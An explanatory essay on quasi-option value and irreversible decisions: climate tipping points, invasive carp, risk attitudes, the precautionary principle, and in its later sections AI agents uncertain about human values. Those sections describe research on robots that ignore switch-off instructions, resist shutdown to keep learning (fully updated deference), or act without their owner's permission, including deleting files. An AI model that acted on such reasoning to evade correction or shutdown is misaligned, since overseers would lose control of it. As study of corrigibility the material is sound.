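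If the pollutant never decayed, the same formula would give thresholds of about $21 with uncertainty and $11 without. Permanence makes early action more attractive because each ton is expected to do more harm, but uncertainty about that harm still doubles the threshold. Pindyck found the same multiplier when harm rises with the square of the stock.

These thresholds assume a single cut to zero. Pindyck also allowed gradual cuts in a version where the harm per ton tends to grow. Without uncertainty, the best policy in that version was to cut emissions immediately from 300,000 tons to about 70,000 and then phase out the rest. Greater uncertainty made the best initial cut smaller.

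The climate may change less smoothly than the harm in Pindyck's model, which drifts up and down. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and does not easily return, as when an ice sheet begins to collapse. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) includes three tipping points in a model of the climate and the economy. Nobody in the model knows where the thresholds lie, and crossing one changes the chance of crossing the others. A government that waits could therefore lose the ability to prevent several changes at once.

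In the model used by *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), such interactions could raise the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, from $15 to $116. The best policy is then an immediate and very large effort that ends emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5°C. This change is much larger than any in Kolstad's results, but it does not measure the value of learning. It combines the risk of tipping with different assumptions about policymakers' attitudes to uncertainty, and both could give a government reason to act even if it expected to learn nothing.

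### Comparing the choices lost

Biological invasions present the same conflict on a smaller scale. Asian carp have damaged fisheries as they spread north through the Mississippi River, which a waterway connects to the Great Lakes. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe the common view that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established in the lakes. Measures that might stop the carp also have large sunk costs.

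Sims and Finnoff compare the point at which the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk cost with the point of no return. The government can avoid the damage if it has reason to act before the point of no return, but if the point of no return comes first, a government that waits until action is worthwhile will always be too late.

*Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (2016) notes that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, and re-examines this result when the tipping point is unknown. It considers both a fixed threshold and a random event as the trigger, using a biological invasion as its example. The results suggest that some lasting disputes over environmental policy may come from different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is.

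In a simplified version, suppose a barrier costs 10 and would keep the carp out for good. Without it, the carp will eventually arrive, with a 40 percent chance of doing damage of 40 and a 60 percent chance of doing none. Researchers will know within a year whether the carp would do damage, but the carp may establish themselves before then. For simplicity, costs this year and next count equally.

Building the barrier now costs 10. Waiting saves that 10 if the carp prove harmless, which is 60 percent likely, so it saves 6 on average. But if the carp arrive during the year and prove harmful, the government suffers damage of 40 that it could have prevented for 10. With a 25 percent chance of arrival that year, this risk adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 30, or 3, to the expected cost of waiting, so waiting is still better than building now by 3.

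| Chance of arrival during the year | Expected cost of waiting | Quasi-option value | Loss from delay with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 percent | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 75 percent | 13 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The government should build now if the chance of early arrival is above 50 percent. Early arrival weakens the case for waiting because it makes delay more harmful and leaves less for the research to influence.

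The best choice depends on how irreversible building and waiting each are. If the government could sell an unneeded barrier for half its cost, building now would cost 7 on average, and the government should build if the chance of early arrival is above 25 percent. If it could instead remove harmful carp for 20 after they arrived, and then build the barrier to keep them from returning, waiting would be better if that chance were below 75 percent.

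The test is to compare the later choices lost by acting with those lost by waiting, weighing each by how likely the decider is to want it and how much it would be worth. Counting choices would be misleading, since most will never matter, and some may be harmful to keep. Sunstein cites Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and suggests that regulators might similarly bind themselves against pressure from interest groups.

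The government may also be able to protect both sets of choices for a while. If a temporary net could keep the carp out during the year of research, the expected cost of waiting would fall to 4 plus the price of the net. When the chance of early arrival is 50 percent or more, the government should be willing to pay up to 6 for the net.

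## Reasons for caution that do not depend on learning

Quasi-option value is zero if the decider will learn nothing before the next choice, but irreversibility can still favor waiting. The case against the Hells Canyon dam rested on forecasts alone, and people have other reasons for holding back that involve no new information. An expected-value maximizer would accept only some of these reasons.

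### Changes that everyone can foresee

Suppose the valley authority knows exactly what each choice will pay. Development pays 10 in the first period but only 2 in the second, perhaps because a cheaper source of power will become available nearby. Preservation pays 5 in the first period and 8 in the second, because more people will want to visit.

If the authority could restore the valley for free, it would develop first and restore later, for a total of 18. If development is permanent, it yields 12 in total and preservation yields 13. Irreversibility therefore makes preservation the best first choice, even though development yields twice as much at first and the authority has nothing left to learn.

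It is therefore too strong to say that irreversibility favors waiting only when the decider expects to learn something. But an expected-value maximizer needs no special rule here, because comparing the plans it can carry out gives 13 against 12. The authority would go wrong only if it looked no further than the first period, or counted on a restoration it couldn't carry out. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti used the same reasoning for Hells Canyon in 1972. Any further reason to wait, beyond the expected value on present information, does depend on learning.

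The theory of irreversible investment also began without uncertainty. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, credit Kenneth Arrow with first solving the problem for a firm that knows its future. A firm that could resell equipment freely would expand until the profit from one more unit just covered interest and depreciation. A firm that can't resell should stop earlier if it knows a slump is coming, since it would otherwise be left with idle machines.

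### Risk aversion and Weisbrod's option value

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists usually represent this with a utility function that rises less steeply as a person gets richer, so losing $100 matters more than gaining $100.

Weisbrod suggested in 1964 that a possible future visit is worth something today. Later economists defined this option value as the option price minus the expected consumer surplus. The option price is the most a person would pay now to guarantee access, whether or not they end up visiting. The expected consumer surplus is the average benefit they would get from access, counting zero if they never go.

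Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that the difference can be positive or negative. Some economists had taken it to be a premium that risk-averse people pay for security, which would make it positive. Two examples show why its sign can vary. Both assume that people's utility is the square root of their money.

The first person has $100 and a 50 percent chance of wanting to visit the park, in which case the visit would be worth $36. The average benefit is $18, but this person would pay up to $19 for guaranteed access, so the option value is $1. Losing the park would be like having a 50 percent chance of losing $36, and risk-averse people will pay a little more than the average loss to insure against that.

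The second person will have either $144 or $64, with equal probability, and will want to visit the park only with the higher income. The visit would then be worth $44, so the average benefit is $22. This person would pay only about $18, so the option value is about −$4. The payment is due even with the lower income, when money matters more and the park is of no use.

Quasi-option value comes from changing a decision in response to news, and neither person does that. Someone indifferent to risk would pay exactly the average benefit, so Weisbrod's option value would be zero. That person could still gain from learning before making an irreversible choice. An expected-value maximizer already accounts for risk aversion if its payoffs are measured in utility, so adding a separate premium would count the same risk twice.

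Risk aversion has no uniform effect on business options either. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) values an investment opportunity at the certain sum that would give its owner the same expected utility. If the project's value tends to return to a long-run average, greater tolerance for risk can raise or lower that sum, depending on how the costs behave.

### When the odds themselves are unclear

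The people in these examples know the odds. Under ambiguity, also known as Knightian uncertainty, a decision-maker can't settle on a single probability and considers a range instead. One common rule for ambiguity-averse decision-makers is to judge each plan by the probability in the range that makes it look worst.

In 2007, Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki applied this approach to a firm that must choose when to enter a market and is unsure how its profits will develop. Ambiguity can lengthen the wait. Suppose the firm in the widget factory example puts the chance of a high price next year between 40 and 60 percent, rather than at exactly 50 percent. In the worst case, 40 percent, building now gains $400 instead of $600, and waiting is worth $618 instead of $773. The value of building now falls by more because building now exposes the firm to the low price, so the advantage of waiting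 grows from $173 to $218. Ferrari and colleagues similarly find that a firm able to expand gradually wants to invest less as ambiguity increases.

Ambiguity can also shorten the wait. Suppose another company offers the firm $700 in cash today for the right to build the factory. If the probability is known to be 50 percent, the firm should refuse, because waiting is worth $773. With the range of probabilities, it values waiting at $618, so it sells. Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, explain that this happens because ambiguity lowers the value of waiting without changing the payoff from acting.

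Few people consider only the worst case. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, study agents who give some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. In their real-options example, more ambiguity-averse agents are more eager to stop waiting. In the best case, waiting is worth $927 to the widget firm, so the firm would accept the $700 if it gave the worst case more than about 74 percent of the weight.

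The effect of ambiguity aversion depends on which option has the unclear odds. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds that ambiguity-averse doctors are more inclined to treat a patient when the diagnosis is unclear, but less inclined when it is unclear whether the treatment works. Its model doesn't determine in general whether such doctors would order more tests or fewer.

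An expected-value maximizer is not averse to ambiguity itself. If it considers 40 and 60 percent equally likely to be the right probability, it uses 50 percent and still values waiting at $173 more than building. The range would matter to it only if it could learn more about the right probability before deciding.

### Refusing free information

Quasi-option value can't be negative for an expected-utility maximizer in the valley, because free information can't lower its expected utility (Good's theorem). But London and Mohseni list conditions that the theorem requires. For example, the decider's action must not change the probabilities of the facts in question, and the decider must be able to count on following through with its plans.

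Other people's reactions can also make information harmful, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two farmers would both benefit from agreeing to share the losses from a hailstorm. If a free public forecast reveals whose field the storm will hit, the other farmer will no longer agree. An expected-value maximizer would foresee this and might prefer that nobody publish the forecast.

Lara Buchak described a different exception in 2010, for deciders who give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) treats this risk-weighting as a departure from expected utility theory. These deciders value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. An expected-utility maximizer weights each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well, while a risk-avoidant decider uses a smaller weight, such as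 the square of that probability.

In the valley's second period, such a decider can develop for a yield of 6 or leave the valley wild for a 0.25 probability of 20. The decider values leaving it wild at 20 × 0.25², or 1.25, and so intends to develop. Someone then offers the earlier survey, free of charge. The survey is right 80 percent of the time, so a positive result would raise the probability to about 0.57 and the value of leaving the valley wild to about 6.5. Because that is more than 6, the decider would leave it wild.

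Before the survey, the possible results of accepting it are as follows.

| Survey result and choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, and the authority keeps a valuable valley | 20 percent | 20 |
| Negative, and the authority develops | 65 percent | 6 |
| Positive, and the authority keeps a worthless valley | 15 percent | 0 |

The expected value is 7.9, so an expected-value maximizer would accept the survey. The risk-weighted value is 6 × 0.85² + 14 × 0.2², or about 4.9, which is less than the 6 from developing without the survey. This decider would therefore refuse free information, mainly because a misleading result could leave it with nothing. For this decider, the quasi-option value would be about −1.1. It would still accept a perfectly reliable survey, which would have a risk-weighted value of about 6.9.

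Philosophers disagree about whether such a refusal is rational. The decider would like to commit in advance to developing whatever the survey finds, but would break that commitment after a positive result. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing how to choose*, base an objection on such conflicts. In their example, an investor has an 11 percent chance of being offered a choice between a safe £1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million, and otherwise receives £1 million. If offered the choice, the investor would take the gamble. But under some risk-sensitive theories, the investor should instruct a broker in advance to choose the safe option if the offer comes.

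Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a theory can't be correct if, by its own standards, people should follow a different one. They raise the same objection to the worst-case rule for ambiguity. But their results depend on which decisions a person expects to face, and they accept that a defender could dispute those expectations.

### The precautionary principle

Public policy often expresses caution about permanent harm through the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Gain-of-Function Research* calls this version relatively weak because it mainly concerns the burden of proof and doesn't require much aversion to risk.

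An expected-value maximizer would accept the Rio version. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10, so paying 5 to prevent it is worthwhile even without proof that the loss will happen. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, think such a principle has practical value because scientific uncertainty delayed action against lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke, though they acknowledge the criticism that it only rejects obviously bad arguments.

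Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require precautions against any possible serious harm, however unlikely it is or however much the precautions cost. Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a rule against risking lasting harm to future generations would forbid both editing an embryo's genes and leaving them unedited. Editing could cause an unintended change that harms the child's descendants, while not editing could leave them with an inherited disease.

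One reply is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, instead of forbidding every option that could turn out badly. This rule, called maximin, usually selects an option, but it ignores probabilities. In the carp example, a barrier costs 10, while waiting could at worst lead to damage of 40. If the chance of early arrival were only 1 percent, waiting would cost 4.12 on average, yet a government following maximin would still build the barrier immediately.

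Another reply is to ignore risks below some minimum probability. *Against the De Minimis Principle* objects that ignoring them completely can't be right. If two options are identical except that one carries a tiny risk, the option without the risk is better, but someone who ignored the risk would consider them equally good.

A more promising reply is to make precautions proportionate to the threat. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* distinguishes this approach from earlier forms of the precautionary principle. Koplin and colleagues also defend moderate versions, some of which give somewhat more weight to threats to future generations than to short-term benefits. They conclude that no plausible version rules out gene editing altogether, and that some might support it.

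Proportionality answers the objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything, but it also makes the principle more like an expected-value calculation. Any remaining difference is the extra weight the principle gives to some harms. An expected-value maximizer would accept that weight if it reflected how bad the harms were, but not if it counted the same harm more heavily merely because it was uncertain.

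### When any one of several people can act

The last reason for caution applies when any one member of a group can cause irreversible harm by acting alone. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not, and their restraint did not prevent the damage.

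Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why such mistakes are likely even when everyone wants what is best for all. Suppose several people independently estimate the value of an initiative, and each will go ahead if their own estimate is positive. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly overestimated the value.

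In the model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should act. One person deciding alone would mistakenly act about 16 percent of the time, but the risk that someone acts rises quickly with the size of the group.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent |
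| 2 | 29 percent |
| 5 | 58 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent |

Irreversibility makes the problem worse because the others can't undo the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even when the others can undo it, the group may waste resources on doing so or on a struggle between people who disagree.

An expected-value maximizer would recognize this reason if it took the other people into account. Its decision to act matters only if everyone else has declined, and their refusals would suggest that its own estimate is too high. It should therefore value the initiative as if its own estimate were the highest. In a version of the model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, a lone decision-maker should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. They can apply this rule without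 talking to each other or waiting for new information.

The same reasoning can favor action. If any member of a group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides, and too few good initiatives will go ahead. Each member should then be more reluctant to veto than their own estimate suggests.

Groups can also reduce the problem by sharing information, voting or agreeing to pause. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the research.

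Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that past pressure to conform may have been strong enough to offset the curse. They accept that asking people to defer to the group could make decisions worse where such pressure is still strong.

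## AI agents uncertain about what people value

Unlike the valley authority, which knows what it would like to find in the valley but not what is there, an AI agent acting for someone else may not know what that person wants. It then faces value uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which utility function it should maximize. An agent can face this uncertainty even if it knows every other relevant fact. For instance, a planning agent may know exactly which trees a new road would destroy without knowing how much the residents care about trees.

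The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people value, because people are unlikely to specify their objectives completely and correctly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the three principles of Russell's proposal: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

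Uncertainty about what people value doesn't by itself make a machine act cautiously, ask permission or let people switch it off, although Russell expects a machine with this uncertainty to do so.

### Averaging over possible values

Suppose an agent considers several candidate utility functions, U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>n</sub>, and gives them probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>. An expected-value maximizer judges an action a by the sum

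p<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(a) + p<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(a) + … + p<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(a)

The mean utility function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, so its value for action a is this same sum. The agent therefore ranks every action as it would if it were certain that the mean utility function was correct. If the action's results are also uncertain, the argument still holds with each U(a) as an expected utility. It also holds for plans with many steps, as long as nothing the agent observes along the way changes the candidates' probabilities.

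*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this result for a robot that takes orders from a person. The robot does best by acting on the average of the preferences the person might have, given the orders so far. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument for longer plans. The argument still works there because a plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects.

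Maximizing the mean utility function may itself make an agent cautious. If a candidate utility function with a probability of 5 percent assigns an action a disastrously low utility, that utility enters the average with a weight of 5 percent. But an agent certain that the average was the correct utility function would be just as cautious. Uncertainty about values therefore gives an expected-value maximizer no extra reason to wait if it will learn nothing more.

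### An archive to delete

Suppose an AI agent is clearing storage space and finds an archive of old files with no backup. Deleting the archive gains 10 if the owner doesn't need it, which is 95 percent likely, and loses 100 if the owner does. Keeping it is worth 0. The agent can also ask the owner, who will reply tomorrow, but a day's delay lowers the gain from deletion by 1.

| Plan | Owner doesn't need the files (95 percent) | Owner needs the files (5 percent) | Expected value |
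|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Delete tomorrow without a reply | 9 | −100 | 3.55 |
| Ask, then follow the reply | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |

If the owner will reply, the agent should wait, because waiting has an expected value of 8.55, compared with 4.5 for deleting now. The quasi-option value is 8.55 minus 3.55, or 5, which is the expected loss from the 5 percent chance of losing 100 that the reply removes. The delay reduces the expected value by 0.95, so asking is better than deleting now by 4.05.

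If the owner is traveling and won't reply, the agent should delete the archive today, because waiting will no longer get it an answer. It is just as uncertain as before about what the owner wants, and the possible loss is just as large and permanent.

The agent may also delete the archive without asking, even when the owner would answer. If a day's delay lowered the gain by more than about 5.26, asking would be worth less than the 4.5 expected from deleting immediately. This could happen if the disk was nearly full and other work was failing. To make the agent ask in every such case, the owner would have to give it a different rule or a larger penalty for deleting files the owner needs.

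Researchers have built assistants that make this comparison explicitly. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a similar method on the ADAPT benchmark. The assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a system trained specifically for the task, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percent better than an assistant that always asked.

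### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used similar reasoning to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action worth u to a person. The person knows u but the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

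A rational person will allow the action only if u is positive. Waiting therefore gives the robot the larger of u and 0, whichever that turns out to be. Without the person's help, the robot can get only the larger of u's average and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

where E means the expected value.

This is a quasi-option value. The first term is V<sub>L</sub>(wait), because the robot learns the missing information from the person's decision before it acts. The second term is V<sub>N</sub>(wait), because a robot that waited and learned nothing would choose whichever option looked better on average. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, so the pure postponement value is zero.

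A robot's incentive to let a rational person decide whether it acts is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the action looks good on average, the incentive equals the expected harm the person would prevent, so only the possible bad news affects it, as with Bernanke's investing firms.

Benavoli and colleagues give a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution. If the mean is μ, which is at least zero, and the standard deviation is σ, the incentive to defer is

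σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ))

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table shows how quickly the incentive falls as the action looks better.

| Mean of u, in standard deviations | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to defer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16 percent | 0.083 |
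| 2 | 2.3 percent | 0.0085 |

The robot in the last row is fairly confident but still has about a 1 in 44 chance of doing harm. It gains so little from asking that even a small penalty for asking would outweigh the gain. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalize a robot for contacting them.

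### People who make mistakes

A person may misjudge an action, and this can make deferring worse than acting. Suppose the person's errors in comparing the action with the alternative have the same standard deviation as the robot's uncertainty about u. Benavoli and colleagues' formula for this case shows that these errors reduce the incentive to defer from 0.40 to 0.28 when the robot's mean estimate of u is zero. When the mean is 1 standard deviation, the incentive falls from 0.083 to about −0.02, so acting without asking has the higher expected value.

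Deferring can leave the robot worse off because, under the rules of the game, it must accept the person's decision even when that decision is probably mistaken. If the robot could hear the person's opinion and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening. Its preferences are ordinary, unlike those of the risk-avoidant decider who refused a free survey because the information had negative value.

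The archive example shows the same thing. If the owner's reply is wrong 10 percent of the time, asking is still worth about 7.2. If it is wrong more than about 30 percent of the time, the agent should delete the files without asking. Above about 37 percent, an agent free to decide for itself would delete them even if the owner replied that it should keep them.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of a person does better, on average, by inferring what the person wants than by obeying every order, unless the person is perfectly rational. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child accidentally switch to manual driving. In their simulations, the robot obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes eventually benefit more from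 disobedience, although the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

A choice that looks like a mistake may also be a response to a question with no single right answer. Benavoli and colleagues consider people who must choose between two options they can't compare. These people may choose differently on different days, and a robot could mistake this for unreliability and defer to them less. Developers often train AI systems on such forced choices, showing people two answers and asking which is better. Benavoli and colleagues would let people report that they can't compare the two.

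### When switching off is irreversible

In the original game the robot makes one decision, so switching off costs it no later opportunities. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider what happens if the game has many rounds. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for models in which a machine helps a person while learning what the person wants.)

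Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot learns that the proposed action is harmful, but it may have a second action to propose. If the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth 49.5 on average over the remaining 99 rounds. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot ignores the instruction.

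Switching off is now the irreversible action. The robot deferred in the one-round game because the person might know something useful, and here it stays on for the same reason. It still avoids the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave point out that the disobedient robots in their examples typically pause or gather information, which may prevent the worst outcomes.

As a remedy, they also suggest letting the person answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "switch off". A person who thinks the robot might have a better proposal can then tell it to wait. An instruction to switch off would imply that the robot has nothing useful left to propose, so a robot that trusted the person's judgment would obey.

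An AI agent can make fewer mistakes by asking people about simple actions, which are easier for them to judge than long plans, but it then has to ask many of these questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Few people would keep such a robot, and one that took its owner's time into account would sometimes act without asking.

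### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The payoffs from running the code are as follows.

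| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 will refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 will agree, because the code is worth 2 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When asked about modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and agrees on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The policy is worth 1.75 overall. The best policy sometimes bypasses the person even though both parties want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

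Asking permission doesn't tell the person which code the AI has written. If the AI could tell them, the person would run the code only when it was compatible, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational person. But partial communication may not help, and they show it can even make the AI defer less often.

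Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three operating system versions, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks. When the person can see the whole number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control.

This loss of control increases the person's payoff in these games. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out things people care about, so maximizing it isn't always desirable. They also note that the most worrying AI systems are likely to know many things their supervisors don't.

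### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that value uncertainty restrains an agent only while the agent still has something to learn, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

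Suppose a powerful agent considers three utility functions equally likely. If it picks one and maximizes it, the result is worth 100 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise, or about 33 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they actually want, but they are less capable than the agent and will achieve only 60. Between these two options, the agent should let them switch it off.

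But the agent can also refuse to switch off, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then maximize that one. If the study lowers the payoff by 5, this plan is worth 95. The agent values the information people have, but it can get that information without giving up control.

Once the agent has learned all it can, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero, and the mean-utility argument applies to any remaining uncertainty. Yudkowsky argues that the agent will stop exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. A capable agent could foresee this and resist shutdown long before it had finished learning.

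In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as its uncertainty falls. Suppose the proposed action is worth 1 on average. If the robot's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, its incentive to defer is 0.40. If learning reduces the standard deviation to 1, the incentive falls to 0.083, and at 0.5 it is about 0.004.

Russell accepts that a machine that can't get any more information could maximize mean utility. While it can still learn more, he expects it to choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. He also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action that people may have reason to stop. A machine blocking a railway line, for example, can't assume that another hour of observation is harmless. In the example above, if the agent estimated a 40 percent chance that refusing to switch off would do additional harm worth 100, the third option would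 be worth only 55, and the agent would let people switch it off.

Russell's other reply is that deference matters less once the machine has learned people's values correctly. If its final utility function is slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9 percent of the best possible result, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Russell thinks the objection relies on a machine that initially gave the truth zero probability.

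Yudkowsky expects a much larger error. In his view, any learning rule that people currently know how to write would give the machine a mean utility function far from human values, and maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. A correct rule would make correction unnecessary, but it would not make the machine accept correction. If the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the machine would not let them fix it.

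Yudkowsky and Russell therefore agree about what happens when learning ends, and the theory of quasi-option value supports this view. They disagree about how accurate the machine's beliefs will be at that point. Quasi-option value can't settle the disagreement, because it measures what an agent expects to gain from information according to its own beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the agent may see no value in information that would prevent a disaster.

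They also disagree about how easily designers could build such a machine. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give a system trained by deep learning a goal defined by things in the outside world, let alone uncertainty about such a goal. Russell replies that other approaches to AI allow more explicit objectives, and that future systems might combine those approaches with deep learning.

### Wrong starting beliefs

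The philosopher Sven Neth gave two reasons in 2025 why an agent might not defer in the off-switch game. It might not value learning, like the decider who refused the survey, or it might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer. The second is a problem even for an ordinary expected-value maximizer, because what it learns from a person depends on its beliefs about that person.

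Ryan Carey made a related criticism in 2018. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it, an agent that starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within a framework designed to prevent this. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent with almost any goal, except for agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their objective and a correct model of the people who supply it.

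In the archive example, suppose a design error makes the agent estimate a 0.1 percent chance that the owner needs the files, instead of 5 percent. The agent believes that the owner's replies are wrong 10 percent of the time. If the owner told it to keep the files, its estimate would rise only to about 0.9 percent. Deleting them would still seem worth about 8, so it would delete them. Since no reply could change its decision, it would see no reason to ask. If its initial estimate were exactly zero, no evidence could change that estimate.

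*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the error doesn't have to be so extreme. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only sensible move for the correct shape but one of two sensible moves for the other. The robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone.

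If the robot initially gives the correct shape a probability of b, seeing the side move raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). For example, 30 percent becomes 46 percent, so the robot still considers the other shape more likely and completes it with its next block. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds confidence in the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it in time. The robot would eventually recognize its mistake if the game continued, but it has already placed the last block.

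The problem in this game is solved if the robot instead expects people to choose moves that communicate their goal, because it then treats the side move as a clear signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where each goal can have a distinct signal, the person can direct such a robot to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Many real choices provide no such signal, and a robot might read one into a move the person made for another reason.

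The robot's model may also leave out something that people care about. Milli and colleagues find that such a robot obeys less than it should, because it can't make sense of orders based on the missing features. Adding irrelevant features makes it obey more. They recommend that designers prefer the more complex model, so that any errors lead to too much obedience rather than too little.

Other researchers do not rely on uncertainty to make a robot defer. Benavoli and colleagues propose that a shutdown instruction take absolute priority over the robot's other tasks. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task. Such a robot would obey even when it expected to learn nothing from the person.

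### The value of moral information

An archive's owner can usually say whether they need the files, but for some value questions nobody is sure of the answer. In 2020 work cited by *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord define moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. This uncertainty could remain even if people knew all the facts.

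They recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which means rating how choiceworthy each option is under each moral theory, then averaging the ratings, weighted by the theories' probabilities. This is the same calculation as maximizing a mean utility function. Moral uncertainty therefore doesn't make a decider who follows this rule more cautious either, unless the decider expects to learn more about which theory is right.

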